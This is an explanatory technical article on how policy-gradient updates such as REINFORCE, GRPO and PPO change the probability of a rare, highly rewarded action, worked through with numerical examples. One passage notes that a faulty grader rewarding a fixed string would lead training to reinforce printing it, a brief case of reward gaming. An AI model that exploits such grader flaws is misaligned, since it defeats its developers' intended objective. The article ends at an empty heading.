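# How a policy-gradient update changes a rare action that earns high reward

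## What does a policy-gradient update do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses among actions, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how good the result was, and adjusts itself to earn more reward in future. The reward applies only to the action the agent took, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with its correct answer, whatever the learner did.

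Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that directly adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions. They make an action more likely if it led to a good reward and less likely if it led to a poor one. The agent learns mostly from its habitual behaviour, because that is most of what it does. Occasionally, though, it makes a lucky excursion, a rare departure from its usual behaviour that happens to earn high reward. The arithmetic of a single update helps determine how much this excursion changes the probability of that one action, and whether it can change a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations.

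### Policies, logits and sampling

A policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) describes it as a mapping from states (the formal word for situations) to probability distributions over actions. In many modern agents, a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters.

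The network first produces an unnormalized score for each action, which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, call the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

P(a) = exp(logit of a) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all actions

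A softmax policy's probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. With two actions, a gap of about 2.2 gives odds of 9 to 1, 4.6 gives 99 to 1, and 6.9 gives 999 to 1. No finite gap makes a probability exactly zero, but a large enough gap can make an action so improbable that it won't occur in any training run of realistic length.

The agent draws its actions at random from these probabilities. On-policy learning uses only actions drawn from the current policy. The program collects a batch of draws, uses them to estimate the direction in which expected reward rises, moves the parameters a little that way, and then collects new draws from the changed policy. Exploration therefore comes from the policy's randomness. Bolland and colleagues point out that the known convergence guarantees require policies to stay sufficiently random throughout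 training, which softmax policies do not ensure by themselves. For that reason, practitioners often add a reward bonus for randomness.

### The REINFORCE rule

The basic update comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He named it REINFORCE, an acronym that spells out the formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". In current vocabulary:

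change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action

The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of the sampled action changes as that parameter increases. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is a reference reward such as the average of recent rewards. The learning rate is a small positive number that scales every step. If the advantage is positive, the update moves the parameters along the gradient and makes the sampled action more likely. If it is negative, the update moves them against the gradient and makes the action less likely.

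The word "advantage" has a stricter sense in theoretical work. Mei and colleagues define it as the expected return after taking an action in a given situation, minus the policy's average return in that situation. A training run only estimates this quantity, by subtracting a baseline from one received reward, and the estimate can be far off.

The logarithm is there for a reason that takes only a few lines to derive. The expected reward is the sum, over all actions, of probability times reward. Its gradient is therefore the sum of reward times the gradient of the probability. The gradient of a log-probability equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so the same sum can also take this form:

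gradient of expected reward = sum over actions of P(a) × reward(a) × gradient of log P(a)

This is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so a single action sampled on-policy gives an unbiased estimate of it, meaning one that is correct on average. Williams proved that, for his whole class of algorithms, the average update points along the gradient of expected reward when all parameters share one learning rate. A single update may well point in a different direction.

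Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update, provided the baseline doesn't depend on which action the agent sampled. The action probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by a constant baseline still gives zero. Individual updates can change a great deal, however. Suppose two actions earn 10 and 11. With a baseline of zero, each action becomes more likely whenever the agent samples it, including the worse one. With a baseline of 10.5, sampling the worse action makes it less likely. Williams discusses the same kind of case. When rewards are always positive and the baseline is zero, learning resembles a random walk with a drift toward the better action, and it can end at the worse one. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update favors the better action. Williams had no theory for choosing among baselines,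 but his review of the experiments convinced him that an adaptive baseline, such as a running average, could greatly speed up learning.

### Reward enters only as a multiplier

For a softmax policy the gradient has a simple form if one looks at the logits and leaves the network behind them aside. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, writes the intended changes as follows:

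- sampled action: logit changes by learning rate × advantage × (1 − its probability)
- every other action: logit changes by −learning rate × advantage × that action's own probability

The changes add up to zero, so whatever the sampled action gains in logit, the others lose between them.

The reward appears in these formulas only in the advantage. The sampled action and the current probabilities determine which logits move and in what proportion to one another. The reward and the baseline together determine the size and sign of the step. The reward doesn't indicate what made the action good or whether another action would have done better. If the advantage is zero, no logits move, even if a human observer could have learned a lot from the episode.

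An action the agent never samples also gets no direct update from its own reward. If an untried action would earn a reward of 100, that 100 appears in no update. The action's logit still drifts, because the second formula applies to it each time the agent samples something else, but the drift doesn't depend on the reward the untried action would earn. The logit falls a little when the sampled action did better than the baseline and rises a little when it did worse, always in proportion to the untried action's own small probability. In a real network, many actions and situations also share the same parameters, so a step taken for one can indirectly shift the others.

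Mei and colleagues show that, averaged over draws, the change in an action's logit is proportional to the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. The logit of a high-reward action with a probability of one in a million therefore changes very little on average. They illustrate this with three actions that earn 5, 4 and 4. As the probability of the best action approaches zero, the whole gradient does too, even though the policy is earning almost one point less than it could.

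This kind of average doesn't show how uneven the individual updates are. The rare action's reward plays no part in a long run of updates, until the agent samples the action. That update then changes the action's probability by an amount that depends on how rare the action was to begin with.

### From actions to tokens

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes how this is usually treated as reinforcement learning. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. An episode, one run from start to finish, is a complete response. The paper studies training on human preferences, in which a second network, the reward model, scores the response. Developers train the reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared. Apart from a penalty for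 drifting away from a reference model, only the last token receives a reward.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum, and the gradient is a sum too:

change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × sum over tokens of the gradient of each token's log-probability

The same reward multiplies the gradient of every token in a response. If a response opens with a stock phrase, makes one unusual guess in the middle and arrives at the right answer, the stock phrase, the guess and the final full stop all get the same multiplier, although only the guess may have mattered. Williams had already worked out this episodic form of his rule for networks that act over many time steps. He noted that it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past times, and was not surprised that it learned especially slowly.

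Ahmadian and colleagues argue for treating the whole response, rather than each token, as one action, with the prompt as the only state. Plain REINFORCE gives the same update either way, but the choice matters for methods that estimate a separate advantage at each token, as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually does with an additional network. In their experiments with Pythia and Llama models on dialogue and summarization data, the basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, so the 1992 rule is useful in practice. They argue that it works because a pretrained model starts with most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which keeps the updates from varying wildly. This concentration also means that the model rarely samples any other token.

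One baseline suited to language models is the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. The update compares each response's reward with this average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also scores each response against its group, and usually rescales the result.

Almost any long response is improbable as a whole, even an ordinary one. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each drawn at a probability of 98%, has a probability of only about 1.8%. A rare action in a language model is therefore better understood as either an improbable token at a point where the text could go several ways, or a kind of response that the model seldom gives, such as an attempt to solve a problem by a method it rarely uses.

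### Two kinds of luck

Williams defines the goal as expected reward because the reward can depend on chance. The environment may present different situations, the agent draws its action at random, and the same action in the same situation may earn different rewards.

Suppose a chess program plays a certain pawn sacrifice in one game out of a hundred, and it wins a game in which it samples that move. The sacrifice may be sound and win most games in which the program tries it. In that case, the program was lucky to sample the move, but the reward was typical of what the move earns. Or the sacrifice may be bad, and the program won because its opponent blundered. The win was then a fluke reward, meaning a reward higher than the action earns on average. Scoring errors can also produce fluke rewards in language-model training, as when a grader misreads a wrong answer and passes it.

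The REINFORCE update from a single trial doesn't depend on whether a rewarded action is reliably good or was lucky. Suppose one rare action earns a reward of 1 every time, while another earns 1 in one trial out of ten and −1 in the other nine, for an average of −0.8. If they start from the same probability and each earns 1 on its first trial, both get the same push. Only later draws can reveal the difference, and a rare action may not be drawn again for a long time. The guarantee about the average update covers luck in both the draws and the rewards, but only as an average over all those that might have occurred.

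Later samples don't correct a scoring error that repeats. If a faulty grading program awards full marks every time the agent prints a certain string, then printing that string earns a high reward on average, regardless of what the designers intended. The update rule therefore treats printing the string as a good action, and later samples of that action will also earn full marks.

### A running example

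The smallest case that shows these effects has one situation and two actions, each with a logit of its own.

| Action | Probability | Logit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 99% | 4.595 | 0 |
| Rare | 1% | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. This rate applies directly to the logits, so it is not comparable with learning rates for a network's parameters. Li notes that the effect of a parameter step on the logits depends on the architecture.

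With these numbers the usual action always has an advantage of exactly zero, so drawing it doesn't change the policy. Williams connects rules of this type with an older literature on learning automata, where they are called "reward-inaction" schemes because they change the policy after a success and leave it unchanged otherwise. The policy in the example therefore changes only when the rare action is drawn. That takes 100 draws on average, and there is about a 37% chance that the rare action doesn't appear in the first 100. In the basic version the rare action earns a reward of 1 every time, so the only randomness is in which action is drawn. In the fluke version the first reward is still 1, but the action earns less on average.

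## How much does one update raise the probability of a rare action?

In the running example, the first draw of the rare action raises its probability from 1% to about 1.22%, a relative gain of about 22%, or about 0.2 percentage points. A short derivation gives both figures and shows why the relative gain would hardly be larger if the action were a thousand times rarer.

### From logits to probabilities

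Let P be the probability of the sampled action, here the rare one, η the learning rate and A the advantage. Under Li's two rules for logits, the rare action's logit rises by ηA(1 − P), which is 0.1 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The usual action's logit falls by ηA times its own probability, also 0.1 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The gap between the two logits therefore shrinks by 0.198, from 4.595 to 4.397. The odds against the rare action drop from 99 to 1 to about 81 to 1, and its probability rises from 1% to 1.216%.

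With more than two actions it is easier to work with an approximation. The log-probability of an action is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total. When the logits move a little, that second term moves by the average of all the logit changes, weighted by the actions' probabilities. So, to first order:

change in log P = change in the sampled logit − weighted average of all logit changes

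The sampled action contributes P × ηA(1 − P) to the average. Every other action contributes −ηA times the square of its own probability. Subtracting the average leaves:

change in log P = ηA × [(1 − P)² + sum of the other actions' squared probabilities] = ηA × (1 − 2P + C)

Here C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the actions, including the sampled one. Li calls it the collision probability because it is the chance that two independent draws from the policy produce the same action. C is close to 1 when one action dominates and small when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for the change in P itself, which is the expression above multiplied by P.

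In the example, C is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, so the bracket equals 1.9602 and the log-probability rises by about 0.196. This means the probability is multiplied by 1.217. The exact factor is 1.216, so the approximation is good at this learning rate.

C has a large effect on the gain. Suppose the rare action still has a probability of 1%, but the other 99% is spread evenly over 99 alternatives. C is then only 0.01, and the same reward raises the action's probability from 1% to 1.10%, about half the gain it gets when a single alternative holds the other 99%. The sampled action's logit rises by 0.099 in both cases, but the logit of each of the 99 alternatives falls by only 0.001, while the single alternative's logit falls by 0.099.

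### A limit on the relative gain

C cannot exceed 1 and P cannot be negative, so 1 − 2P + C is at most 2. To first order, one update therefore raises the log-probability of a rewarded action by at most 2ηA.

The limit also holds without the approximation. The sampled action's logit rises by at most ηA, and no other logit falls by more than ηA, so the sampled logit rises by at most 2ηA relative to any other. The action's odds, and hence its probability, can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(2ηA). In the example, this factor is e^0.2, or about 1.221, so a probability of one in a million could rise to at most about 1.22 in a million.

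A sampled action's rarity affects the update to its own logit only through the factor (1 − P), where P is the action's probability. Lowering P from 50% to 1% nearly doubles this factor, from 0.5 to 0.99. Making the action even rarer has little further effect, since lowering P from 1% to one in a million raises the factor only to 0.999999.

A larger reward does raise this limit. With an advantage of 10 instead of 1, the same update would raise the rare action's probability from 1% to about 6.8%, and an advantage of about 23 would raise it to 50%. One occurrence of the action can therefore change the policy greatly if the learning rate times the advantage is large enough. The limit applies to the ordinary softmax policy gradient but not to the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step according to how sensitive the policy is to it.

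For a language model the limit applies to each token separately. Take a response that contains three unusual choices, each with a probability of 1%, while everything else in it is nearly certain. The response as a whole has a probability of about one in a million. If the update multiplies the probability of each unusual choice by 1.216, it multiplies the probability of the whole response by about 1.8. A single token that started at one in a million would have gained only 22%. (The calculation gives each position its own logits, which real networks don't.)

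### Large on one scale and small on another

Researchers who study language model training have claimed that rare tokens receive the largest updates, and also that the probability of rare but correct answers hardly changes. These claims seem to conflict. The table gives calculated values for one rewarded draw in the two-action setting, using the running example's learning rate and advantage.

| Probability before | Rise in sampled logit | Probability after | Relative gain | Gain in percentage points |
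|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.100 | 0.0122% | 22% | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 1.22% | 22% | 0.22 |
| 33.3% | 0.067 | 36.4% | 9% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 52.5% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 90.2% | 0.2% | 0.18 |

One update raises the logits of the rarest actions most, and it also raises their probabilities most in relative terms. In percentage points, the gain is largest for an action with a probability of about one third and shrinks as the probability moves away from that value in either direction. A 1% action and a 90% action gain almost the same amount. The 1% action's logit rises a lot, but its probability rises only a little because the softmax function turns a logit change into a probability change roughly in proportion to the action's current probability. The 90% action gains little because its logit barely rises.

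RRV and colleagues consider two cases of their general formula. A token that already has nearly all the probability, 1 − ε, gains on the order of ηAε², which is negligible. When N tokens share the probability about equally, the sampled one gains ηA × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). With two tokens and the example's values, this gain is 2.5 percentage points, which matches the increase from 50% to 52.5% in the table.

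The claim that rare tokens produce large updates rests on measurements of gradients. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that, under mild conditions on the network, the size of the gradient that one token contributes at any layer lies between two bounds proportional to (1 − P), where P is the token's probability. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles with GRPO and sorted the tokens by probability. The gradient over all the model's parameters roughly followed (1 − P), and tokens with a probability below 25% had much larger gradients than common ones.

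*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. The gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 was about four times as long as the full gradient (409%), while the gradient from tokens above 0.8 was half as long as the full gradient. The first figure can exceed 100% because it compares the lengths of vectors, not shares of a total. The rare tokens' gradient also pointed in nearly the same direction as the full gradient.

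Yang and colleagues regard the imbalance as a fault. When they reduced the weight of rare tokens, or updated rare and common tokens in separate passes, a smaller model did better on the puzzles than with ordinary GRPO, by 35.9% and 38.5% respectively. This is good evidence that rare tokens have an outsized influence on how the parameters change. But a large gradient doesn't necessarily make a rare token common. In the table, a token at 0.01% that gets the strongest push available rises only to 0.0122%.

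### If sampled, and on average

The results so far assume that the agent has drawn the rare action. The expected change per draw is smaller, because in the example 99 draws in 100 leave the policy unchanged. For the rare action's logit, it is 0.01 × 0.099 = 0.00099. Mei and colleagues' formula for the average update gives the same number.

In percentage points the contrast is starker. At 1%, the rare action gains 0.22 points when the agent samples it, so the expected gain per draw is about 0.002 points. At 50% the expected gain is half of 2.5, or 1.25 points. That is nearly 580 times as much. To first order, the expected gain in probability with two actions is:

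expected gain per draw = 2ηA × P² × (1 − P)²

One factor of P arises because the agent has to draw the action before its reward can affect the update. The other comes from the softmax function, as in the table. For small P, if an action is ten times rarer, its probability rises a hundred times more slowly in absolute terms and ten times more slowly relative to its current value.

The claim that the probability of a rare action hardly changes applies on this scale. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La et al., 2025) starts from the gradient of expected reward, which contains a factor of P, and concludes that improbable correct responses get "infrequent and small updates". It gives two causes, the factor in the formula and the fact that the model rarely samples such responses. In sampled training these are the same cause, because the formula averages over draws and the factor of P reflects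 how rarely the action is sampled. The factor doesn't shrink the update to the logits when the action is sampled.

In their toy experiment, they compared the expected REINFORCE update with a maximum-likelihood update on a choice among 50 actions, two of which were good. The maximum-likelihood update raises the log-probability of both good actions as if the learner had been given them, so it is not scaled by each action's probability P. Starting from a policy concentrated on a few actions, it tended to raise the probability of the less likely good action by the larger factor. According to their analysis, the expected REINFORCE update favors whichever good action is already more likely.

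The average update can be very slow even without sampling noise. Mei and colleagues ran it with exact gradients on three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When they swapped those starting values, the policy first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. The second-best action also earned more than the average, and because it started with five times the best action's probability, the updates raised its probability faster at first.

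*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) calls this trap a "gravity well". It shows that when the best action's probability is close to zero, the softmax policy gradient can easily give a worse action the larger increase, and can even lower the best action's probability. It also proposes a rule that pushes the policy directly toward the action with the highest estimated value, so that the best action always gets the largest increase. This removes the factor of P but requires a value estimate for every action, including those the agent hasn't tried. A policy-gradient agent without such estimates has to wait until it happens to sample the rare action.

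Nguyen and colleagues found a pattern in language models that is consistent with slow average growth. They trained models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. On the problems where performance improved, the original model had already given correct solutions a fairly high likelihood. The problems where performance got worse tended to be those where correct solutions had been unlikely. Slow growth can't fully explain this pattern, because it would leave a rare solution's probability roughly unchanged rather than lower it. The researchers attribute the losses partly to training on other problems.

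### How long until the rare action takes over?

In the basic version of the example, no update lowers the rare action's probability, so we only need to work out how long it takes to rise. We calculated the path below by repeating the exact two-action update, using one divided by the current probability as the average wait before each success.

| Rewarded draws so far | Probability of the rare action | Average total draws so far | Average wait for the next success |
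|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 100 | 82 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 352 | 38 |
| 10 | 6.6% | 487 | 15 |
| 15 | 14.9% | 543 | 7 |
| 20 | 28.0% | 569 | 4 |
| 28 | 51.1% | 590 | 2 |

The action's probability passes 50% after 28 reinforcements, which take about 590 draws on average. Sampling the action for the first time takes about 100 of those draws, and the remaining 27 successes take about 490. The first four successes together take roughly 306 draws, more than half of the total, while the last ten take only about 30. The total has a standard deviation of about 175 draws across runs, nearly all of it from the early waits.

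The probability rises faster over time because each success shortens the average wait for the next. Early on, each update multiplies the probability by about 1.2, which cuts the next wait by nearly a fifth. The updates get smaller as the action becomes common, with the first narrowing the logit gap by 0.198 and the twenty-eighth by only 0.103. But the average wait falls from 100 draws to 2 over the same period, which has a much larger effect. The policy's average reward would therefore barely change for several hundred draws and then rise steeply, even though the update rule stayed the same.

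Above 50%, the probability again rises more slowly. Going from 50% to 99% takes roughly as many draws as going from 1% to 50%. The agent now draws the action most of the time, but each draw raises its probability by less than the one before.

The number of draws an action needs to reach 50% depends largely on its starting probability. An action that starts at 0.1% needs about 40 reinforcements, only 12 more than one that starts at 1%, but it needs about 5,600 draws, more than nine times as many. After the 0.1% action is drawn and reinforced once, the average wait for the second draw of it falls only from 1,000 draws to 819, and a training run may well end before that second draw.

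Developers can shorten the wait by raising the starting probability before reinforcement learning begins. In a similar approach, RRV and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 64 different correct solutions to each of about 7,100 mathematics questions, trained it directly on those solutions, and only then applied GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts was 2.3 to 6.6 points higher than with GRPO alone. One would expect this gain if the extra training had made several approaches common enough to be sampled and rewarded, but the evidence is indirect because benchmark scores don't measure how the probability of any particular approach grew.

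### One sample in a batch

The example updates the policy after every draw. Averaging the gradients over a batch instead divides each sample's contribution to the update by the batch size.

If a batch of 100 draws contains one success and the learning rate stays at 0.1, one update raises the rare action's probability from 1% to 1.002%. Reaching 50% then takes about 540 updates, or 54,000 draws. A higher learning rate can make up for dividing by the batch size, but it also increases every other sample's contribution, so the success still accounts for the same small share of the step.

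Real batches are larger still. Nguyen and colleagues used 64 prompts with 8 responses each, so a single response is one of 512. With a weight of 1/512, the 22% relative gain in the running example would shrink to about 0.04%. If several responses contain the same rare action, their effects add up, but an action with a probability of 1% would appear in only about five of the 512 responses, even if every prompt offered the opportunity.

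Yang and colleagues say that each update uses hundreds of thousands of tokens. Their finding that rare tokens dominate the update therefore describes the combined effect of thousands of different rare tokens with large gradients. A single rare token contributes only a very small part of the update, however surprising it is and however much reward it earns.

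## How does normalizing the advantage change the weight of a lone success?

Averaging over a batch divides a single success's contribution by the number of samples. Many training methods also rescale the advantages before averaging, which partly offsets this reduction, especially for rare successes. The effect is easiest to calculate for GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and used to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

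### GRPO's advantage

For each question the model writes a group of G responses, and a grader gives each one a reward. The advantage of a response is then:

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, though groups of 8 or 16 are common.

Suppose one response earns 1 and the other G − 1 earn 0. The mean is 1/G. For a set of zeros and ones the variance equals the mean times one minus the mean, so σ = √(G − 1)/G. The success lies (G − 1)/G above the mean and each failure lies 1/G below it. Dividing by σ gives:

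- the lone success: √(G − 1)
- each failure: −1/√(G − 1)

With G = 8, the success gets 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With G = 64, the success gets 7.94 and each failure gets −0.13. (Dividing by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation gives slightly smaller values, 2.47 and 7.88 for the success.) *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form for k successes: each success gets √((G − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(G − k)).

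GRPO averages over the group of 64 draws, so a lone success with an advantage of 7.94 has a weight of 7.94/64, or about 0.12, in the update. If the same advantage came from a single draw, one update would raise the rare action's probability in the running example from 1% to about 4.6%.

### The push of the whole group

The size of the total update follows from a short calculation, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the group-standard-deviation identity. Let S be the gradient of the log-probability averaged over the k successful responses, and F the same average over the G − k failures. Adding up the advantages times the gradients and dividing by G gives:

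update = (1/G) × [k × √((G − k)/k) × S − (G − k) × √(k/(G − k)) × F]

Both coefficients inside the bracket simplify to √(k(G − k)), so:

update = √(k(G − k))/G × (S − F) = σ × (S − F)

The last step holds because √(k(G − k))/G is the standard deviation of k ones and G − k zeros. The update therefore moves the model toward its successes and away from its failures, and σ scales the step. If the program subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by σ, each advantage is σ times its normalized value and the update becomes σ² × (S − F). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this version in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and named it Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right".

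The identity is exact for any group size, but it assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect. It also leaves out the original GRPO's division by the number of tokens in each response, which gives each token in a long successful response a weaker push than each token in a short one.

| Successes among 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Push with division (σ) | Push without (σ²) |
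|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of this kind of training, warns that the formula gives the most weight to groups split 7 to 1 and almost none to closely split ones. That is true of the advantage of the one response that differs from the rest, but the group's total push is still largest when it splits evenly. Dividing by σ narrows the difference, because it about triples the push of a group with one success in eight and only doubles the push of a group with four.

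A lone success also makes the direction of the update unreliable. With k = 1, S is the gradient of a single response, so there are no other successes to average out its accidental features. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that, for this reason, the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update rises with the number of successes.

### Eight draws or sixty-four

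In the running example, let each group have G draws in the same situation. Sampling the rare action gives a gradient of 0.99 on its own logit and −0.99 on the usual action's logit. Sampling the usual action gives −0.01 and 0.01 on the same two logits. The contrast S − F is therefore 1 for the rare action's logit and −1 for the usual action's, and the gap between the logits shrinks by 2 × 0.1 × σ. The table gives the calculated results.

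| | G = 8 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a lone success | 2.65 | 7.94 |
| Push of the group (σ) | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Relative gain of the rare action | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| The same without division by σ | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Chance that the group contains the rare action | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| Average relative gain per update | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| The same without division by σ | 0.17% | 0.19% |

A lone success has a larger normalized advantage in a larger group because it lies more standard deviations above the group's mean reward. This advantage grows roughly as √G, where G is the group size, but averaging over the group divides it by G, so the success's push on the update shrinks roughly as 1/√G. Even in the smaller group, the gain is well below the 22% that a single draw produced when each draw had its own update.

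The larger group offsets this by sampling the rare action more often. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the chance of at least one success as 1 − (1 − P)^G, which is close to G × P when P is small. They call hard questions "discovery-limited" and add that the formula overestimates this chance, because a model's responses to one question tend to fail in similar ways.

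On average, an update moves the rare action by 1.3% with the larger group and 0.5% with the smaller one, although the larger group needs eight times as many responses. Without the division by σ, group size barely affects this average, because a larger group is more likely to contain a success but gives it a proportionally smaller push.

Dividing by σ still leaves rare actions at a disadvantage. When successes are so rare that a group almost never contains two, the average push is about P × √(G − 1), which is still proportional to P. An action with a probability of 0.01% appears in about one in 1,250 groups of eight. Dividing by σ triples the push from that group, but the other 1,249 groups leave the action's probability unchanged.

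### Groups that all fail

If every response in a group fails, or every response succeeds, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. In the running example, 92% of groups of 8 and 53% of groups of 64 contain only the usual action.

Bay and Yearick estimated how common unanimous groups are on real problems, using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured over 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated that 44% of the problems would give a unanimous group at a group size of 8, and 17% at a group size of 64. The model had failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on 7.2%. These figures are for one fixed model, and the share of unanimous groups changes during training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more questions to replace them.

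When all responses in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing about the task from them, but it may still change because other terms in the training objective remain active. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it couldn't solve. The reward stayed at zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model contributed to the updates. The responses soon fell to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short responses incur a smaller penalty.

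### The size of the reward gap disappears

Multiplying all rewards in a group by 100 multiplies both the distance from the mean and σ by 100, so the advantages stay the same. Suppose seven responses earn 0.50 and the eighth earns 0.51. The mean is 0.50125 and σ is 0.0033, so the eighth response has an advantage of 2.65. It would have the same advantage if it had earned 1.50. Programs usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 0.0001 lowers the advantage here only to 2.57.

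Group normalization also limits the effect of a single very high reward, because no response in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G − 1). If a response's reward is d above the mean, the other rewards are a total of d below it, so their squared distances from the mean add up to at least d²/(G − 1). Adding the response's own d² and dividing by G gives a variance of at least d²/(G − 1), so the advantage, d/σ, can't exceed √(G − 1). With an unnormalized advantage of about 23, the running example's rare action jumped from 1% to 50% in a single update. Under GRPO with a group of 8, a lone appearance of that action raises its probability by 6.8% in relative terms whether the reward is 1 or 1,000, so a larger reward can't make up for the action's rarity in one update.

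Normalizing also gives trivial differences in reward as much weight as large ones. This rarely matters with rewards of 0 and 1, since any difference is a whole success. At a group size of 8, σ for a mixed group lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division rescales all mixed groups by nearly the same amount. With fractional rewards, σ can be arbitrarily close to zero. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, while training language models to recommend films from Reddit threads. One reward they tried was the share of a thread's repliers who had named the recommended film. If one list in a group contains a film that only one of 40 repliers named, and the other lists contain nothing anyone named, that list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named the film.

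One of their runs with this reward diverged, and the model's measured distance from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally on the same kind of reward with list lengths limited, so Li, Jiang and colleagues treat the fortyfold amplification as a worst case rather than the usual result. Scaling by the standard deviation of the whole batch also kept training stable, but scaling by each group's standard deviation gave better results with their 2-billion-parameter model.

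### Whole batches and learned critics

PPO implementations also commonly standardize advantages, but over the whole batch. The arithmetic for a lone success is the same, with a larger G. One success among 1,000 draws gets an advantage of √999, or about 31.6. After averaging, the push is only 0.032, which would raise the rare action's probability by about 0.6% relative to its current value. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the gain would be 0.02%. The action in the running example is too common to get such a high advantage. At a probability of 1%, it would appear about ten times in 1,000 draws, and each appearance would get an advantage of about 9.9.

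A batch usually mixes many situations, so a success that is rare in its own situation may be common in the batch. Suppose half the responses in a batch succeed, nearly all of them on easy questions, and one response solves a question that the model almost never solves. If the program standardizes the raw rewards over the batch, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and that response gets an advantage of 1, like every other success. GRPO would have compared it only with other attempts at the same question. However, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch preserves the relative size of reward gaps, so a response that is 0.01 better than its baseline gets a hundredth of the advantage of one that is 1.0 better.

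PPO normally accounts for differences in difficulty before it standardizes advantages. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward the policy will earn from each situation, and measures rewards relative to that prediction. In the running example, an accurate critic would predict 0.01, giving the rare action an advantage of 0.99 and the usual action −0.01 without a comparison group. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.5, part of the update would come from the failures instead of the success. A success would close 0.099 of the logit gap, half of the 0.198 it would close with a baseline of zero, and the 99 failures that accompany it on average would together close the other 0.099.

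*DeepSeekMath* drops the critic because it is usually about as large as the policy, which takes memory and computing time, and because it is hard to train well when only the last token of a response receives a reward. Without a critic, GRPO's only information about a question's difficulty comes from the group. PPO's reference point comes from a separate prediction, so a failure can have a nonzero advantage even when all the other attempts failed. In another of Fatemi and colleagues' experiments, PPO kept changing a model on problems the model never solved, and the model's responses grew longer.

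### A bias or a different objective?

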